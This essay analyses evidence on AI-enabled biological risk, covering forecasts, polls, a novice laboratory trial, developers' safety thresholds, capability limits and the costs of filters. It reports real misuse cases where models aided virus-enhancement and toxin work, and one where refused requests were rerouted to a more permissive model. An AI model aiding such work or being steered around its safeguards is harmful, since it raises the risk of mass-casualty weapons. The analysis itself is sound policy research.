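That earlier mistake appears in the institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about digital tests as well as physical skill. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, the exam on troubleshooting experiments.

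A fivefold increase is large for a forecast based on an exam score. The experts were also asked to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and their median estimate in that case was 1.25%. They therefore treated success on a written exam as at least as alarming as widespread success at the physical task. Inexperience can't explain this, because about three-quarters of them reported expertise in laboratory biology. They may have assumed that an AI system able to pass the exam would have many other abilities.

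The median respondent expected AI to reach the exam threshold after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Models released in 2026 score well above o3, so AI almost certainly still meets the threshold.

If the experts had kept to their conditional estimate, they should then have put the risk at about 1.5%. The survey around the laboratory trial still had a median estimate of 0.3%, months after o3's result. The two surveys had different samples, and the second also counted outbreaks that did enough economic damage, which should have raised its estimate. Some forecasters may not have known of o3's score, while others may have expected new safeguards to offset it. In the 2025 study, safeguards on models combined with mandatory screening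 of DNA orders lowered the estimate for the influenza scenario from 1.25% to 0.4%.

Together, the surveys suggest that experts trusted the exam more as a future warning sign than they did once a model had passed it. This could be reasonable if they had expected a model that passed to be very useful in a laboratory, and the one that passed was less useful than that. But people may also play down a warning sign simply because it has been reached and nothing bad has happened yet. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, and the second would be a serious problem for anyone who plans to act when a model reaches a set score on a benchmark.

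The forecasters greatly underestimated how quickly AI would match virologists on the exam and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Both errors are consistent with their having overestimated how closely exam skill and practical help are related.

### What the public thinks

Public opinion is harder to interpret, because small changes in wording can change what a poll measures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct and only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Public warnings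 from people in the industry between the two polls may explain some of the difference, but people can also be concerned about a possibility without thinking it likely.

Few pollsters have asked directly about biological weapons. One of the closest questions is in *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the polling firm Bullfinch Group conducted in September 2025 and the advocacy group Demand Progress published. It asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons "or blackmailing users". Sixty-three percent said yes, but someone worried only about blackmail would also have said yes.

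The public's 63% and the forecasters' 0.3% can't be compared directly, because the first is the share of people who answered yes and the second is a probability. Everyone who answered yes could have thought the chance of a major outbreak was 0.3%, so the figures don't show that the public is 200 times as worried as the forecasters.

Other polls mention biological weapons only as part of a policy choice. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by an advocacy group, 78% preferred "regulatory guardrails" to no regulation. The survey described these guardrails as including efforts to prevent the use of AI to create bioweapons. People can support such a rule without thinking an attack is likely. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses poll results*, 81% thought it unacceptable for AI to give instructions for making weapons, which is a moral judgement rather than an estimate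 of risk.

People may associate AI in biology mainly with benefits. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults on the expected effects of AI in 13 areas, from privacy to household bills. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good effects than bad, by 57% to 16%. The 13 areas did not include weapons, biological misuse or robots. In a survey of 10,000 people in five countries, described in *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, people expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention.

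#### Robots and physical skill

Pollsters have asked more about whether machines should do physical jobs than about whether they could be dangerous. CBS News (2026) asked 2,500 adults in March which tasks they would want AI to do, including driving a taxi. In an older Gallup survey, 48% opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% were in favour. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% were in favour.

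YouGov (2026) gives a better indication of how people see the gap between digital and physical skill. It surveyed 1,099 adults around the beginning of April. Each person compared AI with professionals on a random 15 of 22 abilities, so about 750 people rated each ability.

| Ability | AI is better now | AI is worse now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating software | 34% | 24% | 37% |
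| Scientific research | 26% | 39% | 28% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 54% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 48% | 21% |
| Conducting therapy | 10% | 55% | 14% |
| Stand-up comedy | 8% | 55% | 10% |

People seem to rate AI lower at physical work than at programming, but they rate it lower still at therapy and comedy, which don't require a robot. They may be distinguishing technical work from human work more than digital tasks from physical ones. They also expected surprisingly little progress over ten years, though the survey came before the largest advances of 2026 in mathematics and robot control.

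None of these questions asks people how likely a particular physical harm is by a certain date, or whether skill at mathematics makes a model more dangerous with a robot or in a laboratory. A pollster could ask about each route to harm separately, for example whether an AI system is more likely to cause deaths by controlling a machine, advising a person or hiring someone.

### How writers reported the trial and later warnings

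Specialists who wrote about the trial's null result soon disagreed over what it meant. The title of *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* overstates the evidence, since a trial with nine successes could easily have missed a real benefit. The post mainly argues that novices were the wrong people to test, because AI will help experts sooner and that help matters more for the most extreme risks. It recommends that future studies use realistic attackers and scenarios. This is a good reason not to take much comfort from the trial, but no published laboratory trial has yet shown how much AI helps experts.

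By September 2026, Anthropic had disrupted five cases in which people may have used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. The article quotes Anthropic's statement that the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The cases show that people with relevant expertise seek this kind of help, but not how much the model improved their work.

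Bettelheim and Owens also describe an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. It found that 70% thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. This figure combines beliefs about the present and the future. The experts were most concerned that AI would help less-skilled people and states. The 2025 trial found no clear benefit for less-skilled people, but it used older models, so an expert could accept its result and still expect newer ones to help.

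Coverage of opinion polls also sometimes overstated the answers. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) appeared two days later, apparently about the same poll, but people who see a moderate risk are not necessarily terrified. In a spring YouGov poll that let people choose any number of words for their feelings about AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared", though that was before the September warnings.

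### Mathematics, housework and danger

An AI system that can solve great mathematical problems isn't necessarily dangerous in the physical world, though a reader of this news might conclude that it is. A gripper can miss a handle however well the model reasons. Even high scores on biology exams, which are closer to the feared harm than mathematics is, didn't show how much a model would help novices.

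The evidence supports a weaker claim. Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at other digital tasks, including coding, and a model that can code can program a laboratory robot. A breakthrough in mathematics is therefore a good reason to test a model's physical abilities, especially where people or machines already supply the manual skill, but it can't replace those tests.

An AI system that can't do housework can still be dangerous, because a harmful task can be much narrower than housework. The Harpy drone, for example, could attack radar stations decades before any robot could fold laundry. A model can also contribute to harm by advising a person who does the physical work.

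A high failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. Humanoid robots reportedly fail at about 88% of household tasks. If a robot had the same failure rate at a harmful task and made 20 independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 92% of the time (1 − 0.88²⁰). Failure at housework is decent evidence that a robot can't yet replace a skilled worker in an unfamiliar place, but robots have improved so quickly that this may soon change.

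### Agreeing on measurements but not on risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an attempt to state what experts from many countries can agree on. They agree that models can help with laboratory work in biology but consider the effect on real-world risk very uncertain. The report came out in early February, shortly before the Active Site results. Those results fit the report's assessment well but don't justify replacing "very uncertain" with a number.

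Two people can accept every measurement in the trial and still disagree enormously about risk. Suppose they both believe that 5% of serious attempts to make a dangerous virus would succeed. They could estimate the annual risk of a major outbreak from such attempts roughly as follows:

annual risk ≈ attempts per year × chance of making the virus × chance that it then causes a major outbreak

Two people can agree completely about laboratory skill and still give very different estimates of risk. In an invented example, one expects an attempt every ten years and a 1% chance that a successfully made virus causes a major outbreak, which gives an annual risk of 0.005%. The other expects two attempts a year and a 10% chance of a major outbreak, which gives 1%. This 200-fold difference matches the range in the first survey.

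If a new trial convinced them both that AI had doubled the success rate, both estimates would double and remain 200-fold apart. Laboratory trials can settle arguments about the middle term, the success rate, but neither benchmarks nor novice trials measure what determines the other two. The first term depends on how many people want to cause such harm and can get the materials, and the last depends on how the virus spreads and how quickly health authorities respond.

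## How the evidence enters threat assessments

An AI company has to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, before anyone agrees on the annual risk of an AI-assisted outbreak. For several years the decision was fairly easy, because the models failed exams that a dangerous adviser would almost certainly have passed. Models now pass those exams, so companies need other grounds for deciding.

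### How a failed exam can rule out danger

A test can rule out dangerous capability when the skill it measures is necessary for the harm. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about failed experiments is unlikely to guide a beginner through a long experiment. Evaluators need to know only that a dangerous model would rarely score low, not how much a high-scoring model would help someone. But a high score shows only that the model has one of the capabilities it would need to contribute to the harm.

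Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that 95 of those 100 pass an exam. At first the exam is hard, and only 180 of the 900 harmless models pass. Of the 725 models that fail, five are dangerous (0.7%), so failing is strong evidence that a model is harmless. Later, developers teach their models more biology, and 810 of the harmless models pass. Of the 905 models that now pass, 95 are dangerous (10.5%), hardly more than the 10% an evaluator would assume without the exam.

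Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as of May 2025, let the company release a model with standard safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Poor exam results were an obvious way to show this. According to METR, this approach stopped working in biology when models overtook experts on most of the benchmarks. Developers and researchers built harder tests, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that by early 2026 even METR's long software tasks were becoming too easy to set an upper limit on models' capabilities.

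A laboratory trial could play the same role. If it showed that nobody could complete a necessary physical step, even with the best model, exam scores would matter much less. Active Site's trial can't support such a strong claim, because a few novices in each group completed all the core tasks.

### What the companies' frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

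Anthropic weighs benchmarks, trials and expert judgement together to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It stopped specifying the deciding tests in advance in October 2024 because such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. The company explains its conclusions in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. Its policy guarantees an outside review only if a report on a model that can automate AI research is heavily redacted, or if the company's oversight trust asks for one.

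This flexibility lets Anthropic take account of a surprising laboratory result, but it leaves much to the company's judgement. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* notes that the company acknowledges growing uncertainty about how to measure the thresholds, particularly in biology.

The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the evidence. According to the notes in *CB Threat Models*, the higher threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic revised it in May 2026, so that the weapon need only be as bad as COVID-19, but the model has to replace a specialist rather than just help. A trial in which biologists write better plans with AI is good evidence that the model helps, but much weaker evidence that it can replace a specialist.

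None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns a model's ability to control a robot. One covers AI that automates research in fields such as robotics, energy and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, partly because AI research is easier to assess. It therefore relies on tests of digital work for early warning that AI could automate research in the physical fields.

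The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar pair of thresholds, one for helping novices create known threats and one for helping experts develop new ones. OpenAI first runs automated tests, then checks the results with more detailed work such as expert testing. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "early warning" evaluations with an alert level set below the dangerous capability, so the company has time to respond.

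Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all added safeguards without first showing that a model was dangerous. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold in Anthropic's trial on acquiring biological weapons, and that this was enough to trigger stronger protections in May 2025. Anthropic was more cautious at the time, saying it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule this out. OpenAI gave a similar reason for the extra safeguards on its ChatGPT agent two months later, and Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an alert level.

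Anthropic has since committed to keeping at least these protections whatever its competitors do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. These include filters on dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model.

### A worked example with four steps

The value of better advice depends on how much of a project's difficulty advice can remove. A hypothetical project with four steps that must all succeed illustrates this. The first and last steps are desk work (choosing a workable plan and interpreting the results), and the middle two are bench work. The chances of success are made up, but the 1.4-fold improvement comes from the estimate for a typical task in Active Site's trial.

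| Situation | Plan | Bench step 1 | Bench step 2 | Interpret | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| Good desk help | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.9% |
| Perfect desk help | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 6% |
| Good desk help, bench steps 1.4 times as likely | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 9.5% |

Good desk help more than triples the chance of success, but even perfect desk help can't raise it more than fourfold, because the bench steps all succeed together only 6% of the time. Even a model that gets full marks on every biology exam could be subject to this limit. Gains at the desk and the bench also multiply. The 1.4-fold improvement at each bench step adds 4.7 percentage points with desk help, but would add only 1.4 without it.

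The 9.5% is very uncertain. The last row would range from 2.7% to 33% across the trial's 95% interval for the 1.4-fold estimate. The trial's tasks also involved planning, so the 1.4 may include some help with desk work, which the example would then count twice.

The fourfold ceiling assumes that the steps are independent. More generally:

largest gain from desk help = 1/q

Here q is the chance that someone who can do both bench steps would also get both desk steps right without help. In the example, q is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If people who are good at one step tend to be good at the others, q might be 0.5, and perfect desk help would only double the success rate. But for a skilled technician who has never planned an experiment, q might be 0.05, and the same help could raise the success rate twentyfold.

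Retries also change the result. If people get three independent attempts at each step and notice every failure, their chance of passing a step is 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the chance of passing on a single attempt. The overall chance of success without AI rises to about 25%, and good desk help raises it only to 32%, because many would have found a workable plan by the third attempt anyway.

However, the model may be what makes the retries possible. If people working alone give up after one failure, but a model that explains what went wrong gets them to make up to three attempts at each step, the overall chance of success rises from 1.5% to 25%, about sixteenfold, even though no single attempt is more likely to work. Good troubleshooting could therefore raise the overall chance above the ceiling without improving anyone's manual skill. An automated laboratory could do the same by making the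 bench steps more reliable. If a robot did the bench work, its chance of success would depend heavily on the control interface.

### Novices, technicians and experts

The critics who wanted Active Site to test experts worry about timing. Trained people need less help, so they should benefit from a new model first. If companies wait for novices to succeed in a trial, more skilled people may already have had access to dangerous help for a long time.

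The four-step example supports part of this argument. A trained person working outside their specialty might succeed at each bench step 80% of the time but at each desk step only 50% of the time. Good desk help raises their overall chance of success from 16% to 52%. The novice's chance rises by the same ratio, but the gain is only about three percentage points, compared with 36 for the trained person. Someone who was already good at the desk steps would gain much less, so the people to worry about most may be those with strong bench skills and a specific gap in their knowledge.

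Two past cases also give the critics some support. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and Aum Shinrikyo's weapons staff included people with graduate training in science.

The best argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would want to carry out such an attack. A country of 300 million people would have about 300 of them, while a group of 200,000 biologists with PhDs would have 0.2 on average. Novices would then carry out more successful attacks unless the biologists were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed. But a gap that large is possible if a novice's chance of success is tiny, and an expert's attack might also do far more damage. The comparison also leaves out the many people in between, such as those with a biology degree and a year or two of laboratory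 work.

The two sides are mostly arguing about which threat model matters more, and a trial of either group can't settle that. Trials of experts also have a practical problem: experts vary so much that two small groups might not be comparable. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does two matched tasks, one with AI and one without. Half would start with AI, so that practice on the first task didn't favour either condition.

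### Five cases from real use

Records of what people ask models to do can help with this dispute. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) details the five biology cases the company disrupted.

| Project | What Claude did | Effect of the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing a mosquito-borne virus | Later helped edit research documents | Blocked the original grant requests |
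| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, analysis and writing for weeks | Restricted the work to weaker models |
| Studying how viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Cataloguing and optimising venom toxins | Helped build the catalogue and design software | Mostly did not block it |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Helped with the research and progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

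The people in all five cases appear to have been working scientists, which suggests that the critics are right to want trials of trained users. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and did not publish a count of novices who tried and failed to get help, so we can't tell from them whether scientists or novices are more common. Anthropic separately checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

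Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz points out that scientists have good reasons to study the viruses, which are existing public health threats, and that military institutes also do defensive research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Several users had hidden their location or identity to reach Claude. Koblentz says this could indicate a secret programme, or just scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't investigate further.

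Anthropic judged that its model's help in the bird flu case was limited and mostly clerical, but it had no comparison group. It observed only desk work, so in the four-step example the cases would be evidence about how many people attempt the project and how they use a model at the desk, but not about the chance of success at the bench.

Anthropic's weapons cases from the same period come closer to a physical test. A group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket, and then test-fired one. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Coding skill contributed directly to a real weapon but was not enough to make it work. As in the other weapons-software cases, the group already had the hardware and relevant expertise, so the case is little evidence of what a beginner could do.

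### METR's proposals for regular trials

METR recommends running trials like Active Site's about twice a year. Developers would still run benchmarks on every new model and would use the trials to check whether the benchmarks were still a good guide. At $1.9 million each, two trials would cost $3.8 million a year. METR estimates that the VCT cost only about $0.4 million, but models overtake experts on most such exams within months, so developers have to keep paying for new ones.

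METR considers staffing a bigger obstacle than money because few people have run a long laboratory trial with many participants. Companies could pool their funding, or government AI institutes could run the trials. A permanent team could recruit participants continuously and give them access to each new model as it came out.

METR acknowledges an important limitation of the proposal. A company can release a model, wait for the next trial and tighten the safeguards if the result is bad, but only if it still controls the model. Once people have downloaded a model, the company can't take it back. Even if the model runs on the company's own computers, users would have had several months of access before the trial ended.

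METR therefore wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters for dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that started only after a bad result would have to delay a release or leave the model poorly protected. METR also thinks companies should consider in advance which results would require action. A rise of 15 percentage points in novices' success rate, for instance, would be easier to interpret now that the first trial has measured how often novices succeed without AI.

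### Limits tied to a digital score

A company can act sooner if it uses a measure available while a model is still in training. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to propose limits on AI's intelligence relative to people. Downes (2026), in a work of the same title, quotes their second principle, that passing each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", and thought it amounted to having no limits.

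The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it a week earlier, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each word fragment that actually comes next, then:

loss = −average of ln(pᵢ), and perplexity = e^loss

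The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own private code (lower is better) fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, the probability the models typically gave to the correct fragment of code rose from about 37% to 47%. A small change in the measure accompanied a large change in what the models could do.

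In a reply on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer praised loss as a research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Loss doesn't measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning. Developers can change the number by adjusting the training or the format of the test. A limit on pretraining might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's index of general capability.

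| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their index scores are 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Ranking these models by loss therefore gives the wrong order even for their digital abilities.

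Pretraining loss would probably be a worse guide to physical ability. Berman and colleagues gave a model a pointer for judging distance, which made it much better at controlling a robot arm even though its pretraining loss could not have changed. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures that covers general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would fix some of the problems with loss, but none of these measures directly tests robot or laboratory work.

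OpenAI's proposal is mainly about keeping control of very capable AI, and a limit on general ability might also slow progress in planning experiments or designing robots. But nobody has shown what level of loss corresponds to a given level of physical danger, so companies would need physical tests to decide where to set a limit.

### The case for caution and the cost of false alarms

The main argument for acting early is the size of the possible harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an outbreak that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, and safeguards that prevent half of it are worth $500 million a year. Someone who thinks AI adds only 0.001 points would value the same safeguards at $5 million a year. Forecasters' estimates of the risk differ at least a hundredfold, as in this example, so two reasonable people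 could accept the same trial results and disagree about whether the safeguards are worth having.

Much of the burden of filtering falls on scientists with legitimate questions. A filter might receive a million biology requests, ten of them dangerous. If it catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it will stop nine dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Some of those harmless requests might have contributed to a vaccine or a treatment. METR expects using filters early to help, because developers can correct a filter's mistakes before they need to rely on it.

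Safeguards also prevent less harm if people can switch to another model. In the mosquito-borne virus case, the platform the researchers used began sending requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Gounder reports that no American law required Anthropic to build its filters or publish its findings. A careful company may therefore bear the full expense of a safeguard that prevents only part of the harm.

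Better filters can't fully solve this, because someone developing a drug and someone developing a weapon can ask the same question. After the toxin cases, Anthropic concluded that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users it has verified. This could reduce false alarms for scientists at well-known institutions but make access harder for those without such connections or in countries the company doesn't serve. An anonymous expert told Gounder that the five cases could have involved legitimate researchers seeking the same help as their American and European colleagues.

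A company can correct a false alarm more easily than a catastrophe, but only if it is willing to remove safeguards that prove unnecessary. Anthropic has promised to maintain or strengthen its current biology protections, and its policy does not specify a trial result that would justify relaxing them.
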